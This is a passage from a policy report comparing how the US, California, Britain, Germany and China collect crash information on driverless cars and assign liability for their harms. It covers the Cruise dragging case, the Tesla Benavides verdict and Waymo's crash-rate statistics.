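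The files also leave out how many vehicles each company has and how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies' scores, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. But mileage would help it decide whom to investigate, because ten similar crashes are much more worrying in a fleet that has driven 100,000 miles than in one that has driven ten million. Robotaxi companies already know their mileage.

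### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The human driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

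The software pulled the car over, which is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but it did not recognise that a person was under the car. Although any driver might have struggled to avoid the first impact, a human who had just run someone over would probably not have driven on. The dragging was therefore the most important fact for a regulator judging the robotaxi.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company told journalists about the hit-and-run driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. It held video calls with city, state and federal officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which later investigated for Cruise and its owner General Motors, found that staff on these calls had tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection probably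 kept some officials from seeing it.

California's DMV, however, said that Cruise had shown it footage ending with the first stop, that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, and that it had received the complete video only on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. Both sides may have honestly described what they thought was shown. But even on Cruise's account, its employees knew about the second movement, the most important fact, and relied on officials to notice it in the video.

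The written reports were clearer evidence against the company. The version of the Standing General Order then in force required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA within one day. Cruise did so, but neither that report nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and passenger service. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

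The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A month later General Motors said that Cruise would stop developing self-driving technology, according to Carrier Management, although high costs also contributed to that decision.

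NHTSA's penalty was only about 1% of the current $139 million maximum for a related series of violations. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more, because the company could no longer carry passengers in its main market. NHTSA could not impose a similar sanction because it had no permit to suspend.

Cruise met the short deadline and still left information out, so the 2025 amendment did not remove a safeguard that had worked in this case. Both the old form and the new one rely on a company employee to describe the crash, and an official cannot tell from the description what is missing. The DMV found out about the omission because another agency had different information.

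The duty to report was still useful, because under the order Cruise's misleading account was a false report to the government, which prosecutors could use. If Cruise had been talking to officials voluntarily, its silence would have been much harder to punish.

A better rule would require the company to submit the original video and vehicle data after any serious injury, covering the period until the car had finally stopped and the injured person was clear of it. The company could report the crash first and send the recordings a few days later, which would largely avoid the delay that NHTSA gave as one reason for rejecting proposals for independent verification of reports in 2026. The agency's settlement with Cruise also required the company to report how many vehicles it operated and how far they drove, so regular mileage reporting is evidently possible.

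### California's other reports

Companies testing in California must send the DMV a report within ten days of any collision that causes injury or property damage, even if the damage is under $1,000. The state publishes these reports. Each year, companies must also report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated driving system disengaged, meaning that it gave up control or the safety driver took over.

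Disengagement figures are a poor way to compare companies. A cautious safety driver who takes over early produces more disengagements than one who waits, and a company can improve its figures by testing on easier roads. At worst, a company might discourage its drivers from intervening, which would improve its figures but make the tests more dangerous.

The reports also cover only testing, so they leave out the miles a robotaxi company drives under its permit for regular service. The public utilities commission collects separate data on passenger trips, including distance. Getting a complete picture of one company means combining records from two agencies that use different categories.

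In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement count with more frequent reports on miles driven and specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars immobilised in traffic. These are better measures because they record what the car did on the road, while disengagement counts depend on how cautious the safety driver was. Companies would have to report a stalled robotaxi that blocked an ambulance even if there was no collision, whereas the federal order covers only crashes.

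Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. This creates a record that doesn't depend on the company noticing the mistake or describing it candidly. California's politicians want to keep the driverless-car industry in the state, but they still demand more information than the federal government does.

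### Offences and inspectors in Britain

The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with omissions like Cruise's. A company commits an offence if it gives officials false or misleading safety information or withholds information it must provide, and an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company must also nominate an individual to answer for the information it supplies, and prosecutors can charge that person as well as the company.

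In Britain, Cruise could not safely have relied on a video alone to show that its car had dragged someone, because its nominated individual would have had a strong personal reason to mention it. The offences also cover information that a company gives when it applies for authorisation, so a company cannot lawfully hide a known fault until after launch.

The Act also provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, much as Britain's air accident investigators do. They will have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. Company engineers may speak more freely to inspectors who are not building a case against them. The Act also creates offences that can lead to prison, but these target people who conceal a design mistake from the regulator, so an engineer can still admit an honest one to an inspector.

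The Law Commissions recommended both parts after several years of review, and both stayed in the Act despite the government's wish to lead on driverless cars. But the passenger pilots will run without the inspectors until the full Act applies.

The public will be able to see inspectors' findings and the government's annual review of how driverless vehicles perform. The Act does not itself require companies to publish a list of crashes or the distance their cars have driven, although ministers could require both through regulations.

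### Recorded data in Germany and China

German law relies more on data recorded by the car than on reports written by the company. The keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must store specified data whenever there is an accident, a near miss, an unplanned swerve or an intervention by the technical supervisor. The data include the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the weather, the software version and any commands the vehicle received from outside. The KBA can demand these data.

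Position and speed data from a German robotaxi would show that it had moved again after hitting someone, whatever the company's report said. The German law also covers near misses, which NHTSA has declined to collect because of the extra work. However, the KBA gets the data only if it knows that something happened and asks for it. Makers must notify the KBA immediately if they discover that someone has tampered with a vehicle's electronics, but this duty doesn't cover ordinary crashes.

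For Level 3 cars, the recorder must store when and where control passed between the driver and the system. The car's keeper normally deletes this data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The data can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but it would not explain why the system drove badly.

Outsiders can see little of this. The KBA may give non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public authorities, which helps accident research, but it publishes neither a crash file comparable to NHTSA's nor each company's mileage. German privacy law is one reason for caution, because a record of a car's position can reveal where its passengers live. The law does not prevent the KBA from publishing each fleet's total crashes and kilometres.

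China's 2021 national trial rules require test cars to keep data from at least 90 seconds before an accident or system failure. If a crash kills or seriously injures someone, the company must report it to the authorities within 24 hours and send a full analysis within five working days after the police decide who was responsible. Chinese officials may therefore receive a more thorough account than the first report NHTSA gets.

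The 90-second minimum covers only the time before a crash, so a recorder that stored nothing more would show why a car hit a pedestrian but not whether it dragged her afterwards. Newer Chinese standards also require recorders in automated vehicles.

| Place | Main source of information | What the public can see | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Company reports to NHTSA | Monthly crash files, with some details withheld | Not included |
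| California | Company reports, and police notices since July 2026 | Crash reports and annual testing figures for each company | Included for tests; collected separately for passenger services |
| United Kingdom | Company reports, and inspectors once the full Act applies | Inspectors' findings and an annual review, once the full Act applies | Not required by the Act itself |
| Germany | Data stored by the vehicle, which the KBA can demand | No regular crash file; researchers may obtain some data | Not published for each company |
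| China | Company reports and vehicle recorders | Selected cases and national totals | Published as totals, without matching crash counts |

The United States publishes more about individual crashes than Britain, Germany or China, even after the 2025 amendment. Germany and Britain give officials better ways to check a company's account of a crash, but British inspectors have not started work and Germany still has few robotaxis. An American regulator could adopt the German recording duty or the British disclosure offences without delaying launches, because both cover only the records a company must keep and the information it must disclose.

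## Who pays when a driverless car causes harm

A crash report can lead to a recall, but it doesn't get the injured person compensated. Suppose a driverless taxi is turning across a cycle lane at night. Its software loses track of a cyclist as she passes behind a parked van, and the taxi knocks her down. She had working lights and broke no rule. Her broken leg costs her 100,000 pounds, euros or dollars in care and lost earnings. The company that runs the taxi bought the vehicle and its software from another company.

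All four countries would let the cyclist claim the money from someone, but they differ on who that is and on whether she has to show what went wrong in the software.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

In Britain, Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim if a vehicle that ministers have listed as able to drive itself causes an accident while doing so. The cyclist has to show that the taxi caused the crash while driving itself, but she doesn't have to find the software error or prove that anyone was careless.

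If she had been riding without lights and a court held her one-fifth to blame, she would receive £80,000. But the operator's neglect would not reduce her payment. An insurer may refuse to compensate a policyholder who failed to install an update he knew was critical to safety, but it must still pay a stranger the car injures. It can then recover the money from the policyholder, as far as the policy allows.

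After settling with the cyclist, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to her. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* gives the manufacturer and the software provider as examples. If the insurer recovers more than it paid her, it must give her the difference. The insurer still has to prove its case against the maker under ordinary law, so the Act moves that task from the injured person to a company that can afford lawyers.

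Part 1 of the 2018 Act came into force in April 2021 but has had little practical use. Uber and Wayve's cars in London have drivers who must watch the road, so the cars are not "driving themselves" in the legal sense. A cyclist hit by one would bring an ordinary motor claim. The Department for Transport requires operators in the coming pilots to have insurance that covers liability under the Act.

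Compensation is separate from criminal blame. Nobody sits at the wheel of the taxi, but a private owner might one day sit at the wheel while his car drives itself home from work. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" and protects him from prosecution for the way the car drives, so he commits no offence if it runs a red light while driving itself.

The user-in-charge loses this protection if the car tells him to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the car then breaches certain requirements of its own authorisation. The protection does not cover unpaid tolls, or someone who tampers with a car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. Prosecutors can still charge a user-in-charge who is drunk, because the protection covers only how the car drives. An accused motorist must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time, and the company may hold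 the data he needs to do so. Like most of the Act, these provisions will probably not apply until late 2027.

British ministers wanted fully self-driving vehicles on the roads by 2021, and Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* described the 2018 Act as an important step towards that target. The ambition to lead therefore came before the Act and probably helped it get parliamentary time. The Act gave victims a new right and left makers exposed to claims from insurers, who have more money and patience to pursue them than most victims do, so the ambition did not shift costs from companies to victims. Insurers and lawyers had asked for a clear rule in the 2016 Lords inquiry, which explains the Act's content better than the ministers' rhetoric does.

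The 2024 Act places more obligations on companies in return for permission. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* presents the authorised company's responsibility for the driving as building on the earlier insurance scheme. This has not deterred the leading firms. Waymo and Wayve praised Britain's position in the industry in the government's announcement *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, though companies that need permits have a strong incentive to be positive.

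### Germany: the keeper pays

In Germany, the cyclist would claim compensation from the taxi's keeper (here, the operating company) and its insurer. Germany made keepers strictly liable long before driverless cars existed, and its 2021 law on autonomous driving did not change that rule. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that the law contains no new division of liability between people and machines. The keeper pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which is liable under general product law if the vehicle was defective.

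In 2017 Germany doubled the limit on this strict liability for automated driving, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage, according to CMS. A crash involving a full driverless bus might approach that limit. Victims whose losses exceeded it would have to prove negligence to recover the rest.

If the technical supervisor had carelessly approved the taxi's turn, the cyclist could also sue the supervisor under ordinary negligence law, and the keeper would be liable for the supervisor's mistake. The Library of Congress says that keepers must buy additional liability insurance for the supervisor, but CMS finds no insurance duty specific to driverless vehicles. The Library of Congress is more likely to be right, because the 2021 law amended Germany's Compulsory Insurance Act as well as its Road Traffic Act.

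A German motorist using a Level 3 system has less protection than a British user-in-charge will have. Under the 2017 law, the motorist remains the driver even while the system is driving. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, German law presumes that the driver is at fault after an accident unless the driver can show otherwise. The car's recorder can help the driver show this.

In 2017 the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, recommended extending strict liability to the makers of cars with Level 3 and 4 systems, but the proposal failed. Had it passed, the cyclist could have claimed directly from the taxi's maker without proving a defect. She would have gained little, because the keeper's insurer already has to pay her. The keeper and its insurer would probably have gained more, since they must currently prove a defect to recover the money from the maker.

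Gen Re does not say why the proposal failed, but legislators had a simple reason to reject it, since victims could already claim from keepers. Economic ambition may also have played a part, because the proposal's failure kept costs away from carmakers. Gen Re cites a study for the economics ministry which predicted that driver assistance and automated driving would be worth €8.8 billion a year to Germany by 2025 and create nearly 130,000 jobs. The car industry warmly welcomed the law. In the same reform, legislators raised the ceiling on what keepers owe, so permission for Level 3 driving came with a heavier duty to pay for keepers, but not for the companies that designed the systems.

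### New European rules for makers

Germany will change makers' liability for defective products on 9 December 2026, when it applies a new EU directive. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026) calls this the country's first major product liability reform since 1989.

Germany has met the deadline. The cabinet adopted the bill in December 2025, and the Bundestag set the final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). A press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the law takes effect on 9 December, the last day the directive allows. Austria will be late. As of 4 December, its government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue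 Produkthaftung*).

The new law counts software and AI systems as products, so the cyclist could sue the company that wrote the driving software even if another company built the taxi. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a guide by the German chamber of industry and commerce, adds that the law removes the cap on makers' liability and requires companies to produce relevant evidence in court. A taxi's software may change many times after it leaves the factory, and a company can also be liable for faulty updates or for failing to supply security updates, as long as it still controls the software.

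The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court may presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. In our example, the cyclist might show that the taxi turned into a clearly lit bicycle in good weather, and the maker would then have to explain why its software was not at fault. DIHK told the Bundestag that the German bill's rules on the burden of proof went further than the directive required and would cause disproportionate paperwork. Companies will need better records, but a company that lets software drive on public roads should keep them anyway.

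The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The German text originally said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). A robotaxi sold in Hamburg this November therefore stays under the old law, while the vans Volkswagen plans to build in series from 2027 will come under the new one.

This law also covers kettles and phone apps, so the race to lead in driverless cars can hardly explain it. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government said it aimed for a working European market and a high level of consumer protection. The cyclist will still have to establish a defect, even if only through a presumption, so Germany has not adopted what the Bundesrat wanted in 2017. But general consumer law has moved German makers closer to the Bundesrat's position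 than the country's driverless-car laws did.

### The United States: fault, defects and juries

An American cyclist could sue more companies but would have to prove more. She could sue the operator for negligence, arguing that it should have known the taxi was unsafe, or sue the maker for selling a defective product. If the taxi had run a red light, the violation would be strong evidence by itself. But because the taxi's software lost track of her, her lawyers may need its logs and an expert to interpret them. The company doesn't have to settle, though it may do so quickly if the video looks bad.

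Several states have changed the legal meaning of "driver". Florida's statute treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is switched on. Texas's 2017 law instead named the owner of the system as the operator. These definitions let an empty car comply with laws written for drivers and help the police decide who should get a ticket, but they do much less to determine who compensates a victim. Texas expressly limited its definition to compliance with traffic law. In Florida, software cannot pay damages, so an injured cyclist would still need to show that a company was liable for what the software did.

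Michigan went further in a law of December 2016. A vehicle manufacturer that runs an automated taxi fleet under the state's special scheme must accept liability whenever its driving system is at fault. Michigan's politicians were trying to keep their state at the centre of the car industry, so in this American case the wish to lead came with more responsibility for companies. Manufacturers could accept this liability fairly easily, because a company that both designs the system and runs the fleet would have trouble blaming anyone else.

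The federal changes to vehicle standards leave these claims largely intact. Under a long-standing federal law, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from ordinary liability. A jury could therefore still find a robotaxi defective even if NHTSA had allowed it to operate without a brake pedal.

### The Benavides verdict

The best-known American verdict in this area concerns driver assistance, not a driverless car. On 25 April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

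In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the victims' losses totaled $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

Tesla said it would owe much less even if it lost its appeal, because the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and bring the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the limit at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

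The judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed, and the case is still pending.

In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, their main argument is that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and an insurers' association filed a supporting brief the same day. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) warns against a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

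Like leadership rhetoric, the states' argument treats the cost of legal duties as a threat to progress. The argument is stronger against punitive damages than against compensation. A jury can set punitive damages at almost any amount, so a company can't easily plan for them. Compensation only makes the company pay for its share of the harm its product caused. If paying $43 million for one death and one grave injury makes a product unprofitable, the product probably injures too many people.

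So far the argument has not shifted costs away from companies. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

The Benavides verdict is a poor guide to the cyclist's claim. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on a driver who had stopped watching the road. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so the companies might well have to pay more than a third of the damages. But her lawyers could make less use of advertising, because she bought nothing and relied on no slogan. In Benavides, the jury weighed Tesla's advertising against what the system could really do.

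Juries seldom decide such cases. In September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that the terms were confidential and that Tesla had settled several similar cases shortly before trial. A settlement pays a family sooner but keeps the evidence from families who sue later.

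### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Uber settled with the Tempe victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court had to decide whether Uber's software was defective, or whether Uber was careless to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

The criminal case took much longer. In March 2019 a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, who had taken the case because of a conflict of interest, announced no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

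The outcome was lopsided, given that the NTSB had blamed both the driver's inattention and Uber's weak safeguards. One legal reason is that prosecutors find it easier to prove that one person was watching a television programme than that a company was criminally careless. Arizona's enthusiasm for the industry is a less convincing explanation, because the officials who had courted Uber did not make the charging decision.

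British law would not have spared the safety driver either. It protects a user-in-charge only in a vehicle that is authorised and can safely drive itself, and a test car that needs constant watching meets neither condition. Companies can therefore still staff a prototype with a person whose job is partly to take the blame. A testing permit that required companies to supervise safety drivers properly would protect the drivers as well as pedestrians.

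### China: one city's answer

China's national road safety law favours a cyclist hit by a car. The vehicle's compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit, and the vehicle's side usually has to cover the rest unless the cyclist was at fault. But legislators wrote the law for human drivers, and it does not specify who counts as the vehicle's side when software is driving.

Shenzhen's regulations of August 2022 require the driver, if there is one, to compensate the victim when the car's side is to blame. If a fully autonomous car has nobody driving it, its owner or manager must pay. Whoever pays can then claim compensation from the maker or seller if a defect caused the accident.

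The cyclist in Shenzhen would therefore claim from the taxi company, much as in Germany. The rule is harsher on private motorists, because someone using a Level 3 system could have to pay for the system's mistake and then bear the expense of proving a defect to the company that built it.

Shenzhen passed these regulations to attract the industry, and under them injured people do not claim first against the carmaker. Germany uses the same order of payment and adopted it for unrelated reasons, so the order does not by itself show that Shenzhen was favouring carmakers. The Shenzhen rule also makes robotaxi companies pay for harm caused by their own fleets, which gives them certainty about liability without exempting them from it.

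The national bill of August 2026 would make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations, but fines for those violations would not compensate people injured in a crash. Until the legislature decides who must compensate them, a victim's legal position may depend on the city where the crash happens.

### Clear rules and expensive proof

The record gives only modest support to the claim, often made by companies, that clear liability rules help them launch. The reasoning is sound, since clear rules make a fleet easier to insure. But Britain has had its insurer-first rule since 2021 and Germany has had keeper liability for generations, and neither has a regular driverless taxi service. The United States has several, despite leaving liability to fifty states and their juries. Unclear liability evidently did not stop Waymo, whose owner can afford to pay claims itself, though it may still deter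 a bus company in a small town.

| Place | Whom the cyclist claims from first | What she has to show | How the cost may reach the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The taxi's insurer | The taxi caused the crash while driving itself | The insurer claims from the maker |
| Germany | The keeper and its insurer | The taxi's operation injured her | The keeper or its insurer claims for a defect |
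| United States | The operator, the maker or both | Carelessness or a defect | She sues the maker, or the operator seeks a share |
| Shenzhen | The taxi's insurer, then its owner or manager | The taxi's side was responsible | The owner or manager claims for a defect |

Clear rules do little for victims who still have to prove a software defect. More than six years passed between the Benavides crash and the verdict. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Lawyers will finance a case like that when a young woman has died and the claim is worth tens of millions, but not when the injury is a broken leg.

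If having experts analyse the taxi's software costs £150,000, it isn't worth doing for the cyclist, whose claim is for £100,000, but it could easily be worth doing for an insurer that has paid 40 similar claims totalling £4 million. The British and German systems therefore pay the victim without an investigation and leave the investigation to someone who may find it worthwhile.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the insurer may not pursue the company that wrote the faulty software, perhaps because it has only three claims or prefers to raise the operator's premium. That company then pays nothing, at least directly. This isn't a problem when one company writes the software and runs the taxis, as Waymo does, because it pays for its own mistakes through its premiums or its losses. It matters more for partnerships such as Uber and Wayve's, in which one company supplies the driving system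 and another the customers. The operator would then have to put pressure on its supplier itself, by making the supplier promise to cover such claims or by buying its next taxis from someone else.

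## What the crash record can and cannot show

If looser rules make driverless cars more dangerous, the cars should injure more people per mile where the rules are looser. To check this, we need crash counts and mileage for the same fleet in several places. Waymo publishes both, so most of what researchers know about the safety of driverless cars comes from one company.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

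By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. By the same calculation, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about three instead of 58.

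| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

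Waymo counts its own injury crashes from its reports to NHTSA, including any crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

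The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, about half the 169 that human drivers would have had. An automated car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

The comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. This matches how police records count vehicles, but it leaves out some of the harm a badly placed robotaxi can do, such as a collision between two other cars that swerved to avoid it. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Beating the average human driver doesn't show that a car meets the higher British standard of a careful and competent driver.

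### What other researchers found

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* applied it to 56.7 million miles. An earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Peer review makes mistakes in the method less likely, but the work still isn't independent of Waymo.

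The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes up to the end of 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

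That is a 68% reduction. Humans and Waymo divided their driving differently among the study's four cities, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the reduction to 67%. Injury crashes fell by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. One reason is that about half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an air bag went off, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by 82%.

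Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In a study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, they had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo describes the study as still under peer review.

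These studies find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and concentrated on the dense streets where its cars operate. Waymo's choice of area probably makes the comparison fairer, but the two baselines still differ about fivefold. Waymo's advantage is large enough to appear with either baseline, but a company whose cars were only 20% better than human drivers could look better or worse than them depending on the method.

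### Dangerous faults in a safe fleet

In July 2026 Claims Journal reported that Waymo had recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. Waymo later returned to freeways, and in November its cars again drove into a construction closure. That incident led to California's freeway ban. Either the first repair did not work or it did not cover enough situations.

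These failures hardly affect the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus also enters the crash count only if it hits someone. Teoh and colleagues note that the NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a fault that eventually kills a child.

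A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a driver who misreads a school bus endangers only the children on one route. An update can remove a fault from all those cars at once, or introduce a new one just as quickly. Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since driverless service began, so they describe the fleet's past safety better than they predict its safety after the next update.

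Crash counts also miss the harm driverless cars cause by getting in the way. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient may die without appearing in any crash file. Morrison, the head of NHTSA, pointed out that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". His July letter to the industry specified no penalties (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Nobody has published a rate for such delays, so we can't weigh them against the injuries Waymo's cars avoid.

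### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Much less is known about the other fleets, because NHTSA does not adjust its crash totals for mileage and the other companies publish little or no mileage data. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes serious enough for a police report. That would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven one million miles, but lower than Waymo's rate if they had driven ten million.

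The IIHS study ended before Tesla began its robotaxi service, and reports of Teslas hitting fixed objects in Austin don't include how many miles the cars drove without incident. Tesla's large total of driver-assistance miles can't substitute for driverless mileage, because those cars had human drivers. Baidu publishes how far its cars have driven but no matching count of crashes.

Because the mileage is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. If driverless cars have become especially good at junctions, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The mix can show what kinds of mistakes the cars make but not how often, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

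### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Suppose human drivers have 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent American average, and a driverless fleet has had none. To be 95% confident that the fleet's true rate is lower, we divide 3 by the human rate:

3 ÷ (1.25 ÷ 100 million) = 240 million miles

At the human rate, a fleet would average three deaths over 240 million miles, but about one time in 20 it would have none by chance. So a fleet that covers that distance without a death is either safer than human drivers or has had one-in-20 luck. If it had a single death, it would need to cover about 380 million miles to provide equally strong evidence that it is safer.

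Waymo has passed 240 million miles, but it says that it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes in its areas. It publishes no separate count of deaths, which does not mean that there have been none. The national average for fatal crashes is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes fast rural roads and freeways.

The IIHS data show that having no fatal crashes over shorter distances is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the study's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

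No company can prove before launch that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A hundred test cars driving 40,000 miles a year each would need 60 years to cover 240 million miles. Regulators therefore have to rely on injuries, near misses and evidence about how the company works.

### Strict and lenient states

Waymo drives in California, which has the strictest permits of the states discussed so far, and in Arizona and Texas, which mostly rely on companies' own declarations. Its figures imply about 113 injury crashes in its two California areas and 63 in Phoenix and Austin. The rate per mile was 27% lower in the two lenient states. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20.

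Comparing Waymo with local human drivers reverses that result, which a supporter of light regulation could quote. Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in California and 75% fewer in Phoenix and Austin. In the IIHS study, the order reverses again, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Part of this last gap arises because drivers must report crashes that cause $300 of damage in Arizona but $1,000 in California, so Arizona's police record more minor human crashes to compare Waymo with.

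Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues set out to compare states by their rules, and a study that did would need data on far more crashes. Suppose one state really has 25% more injury crashes per mile than another, and a company drives the same distance in both. A researcher would need records of about 280 injury crashes in the safer state and 350 in the other to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

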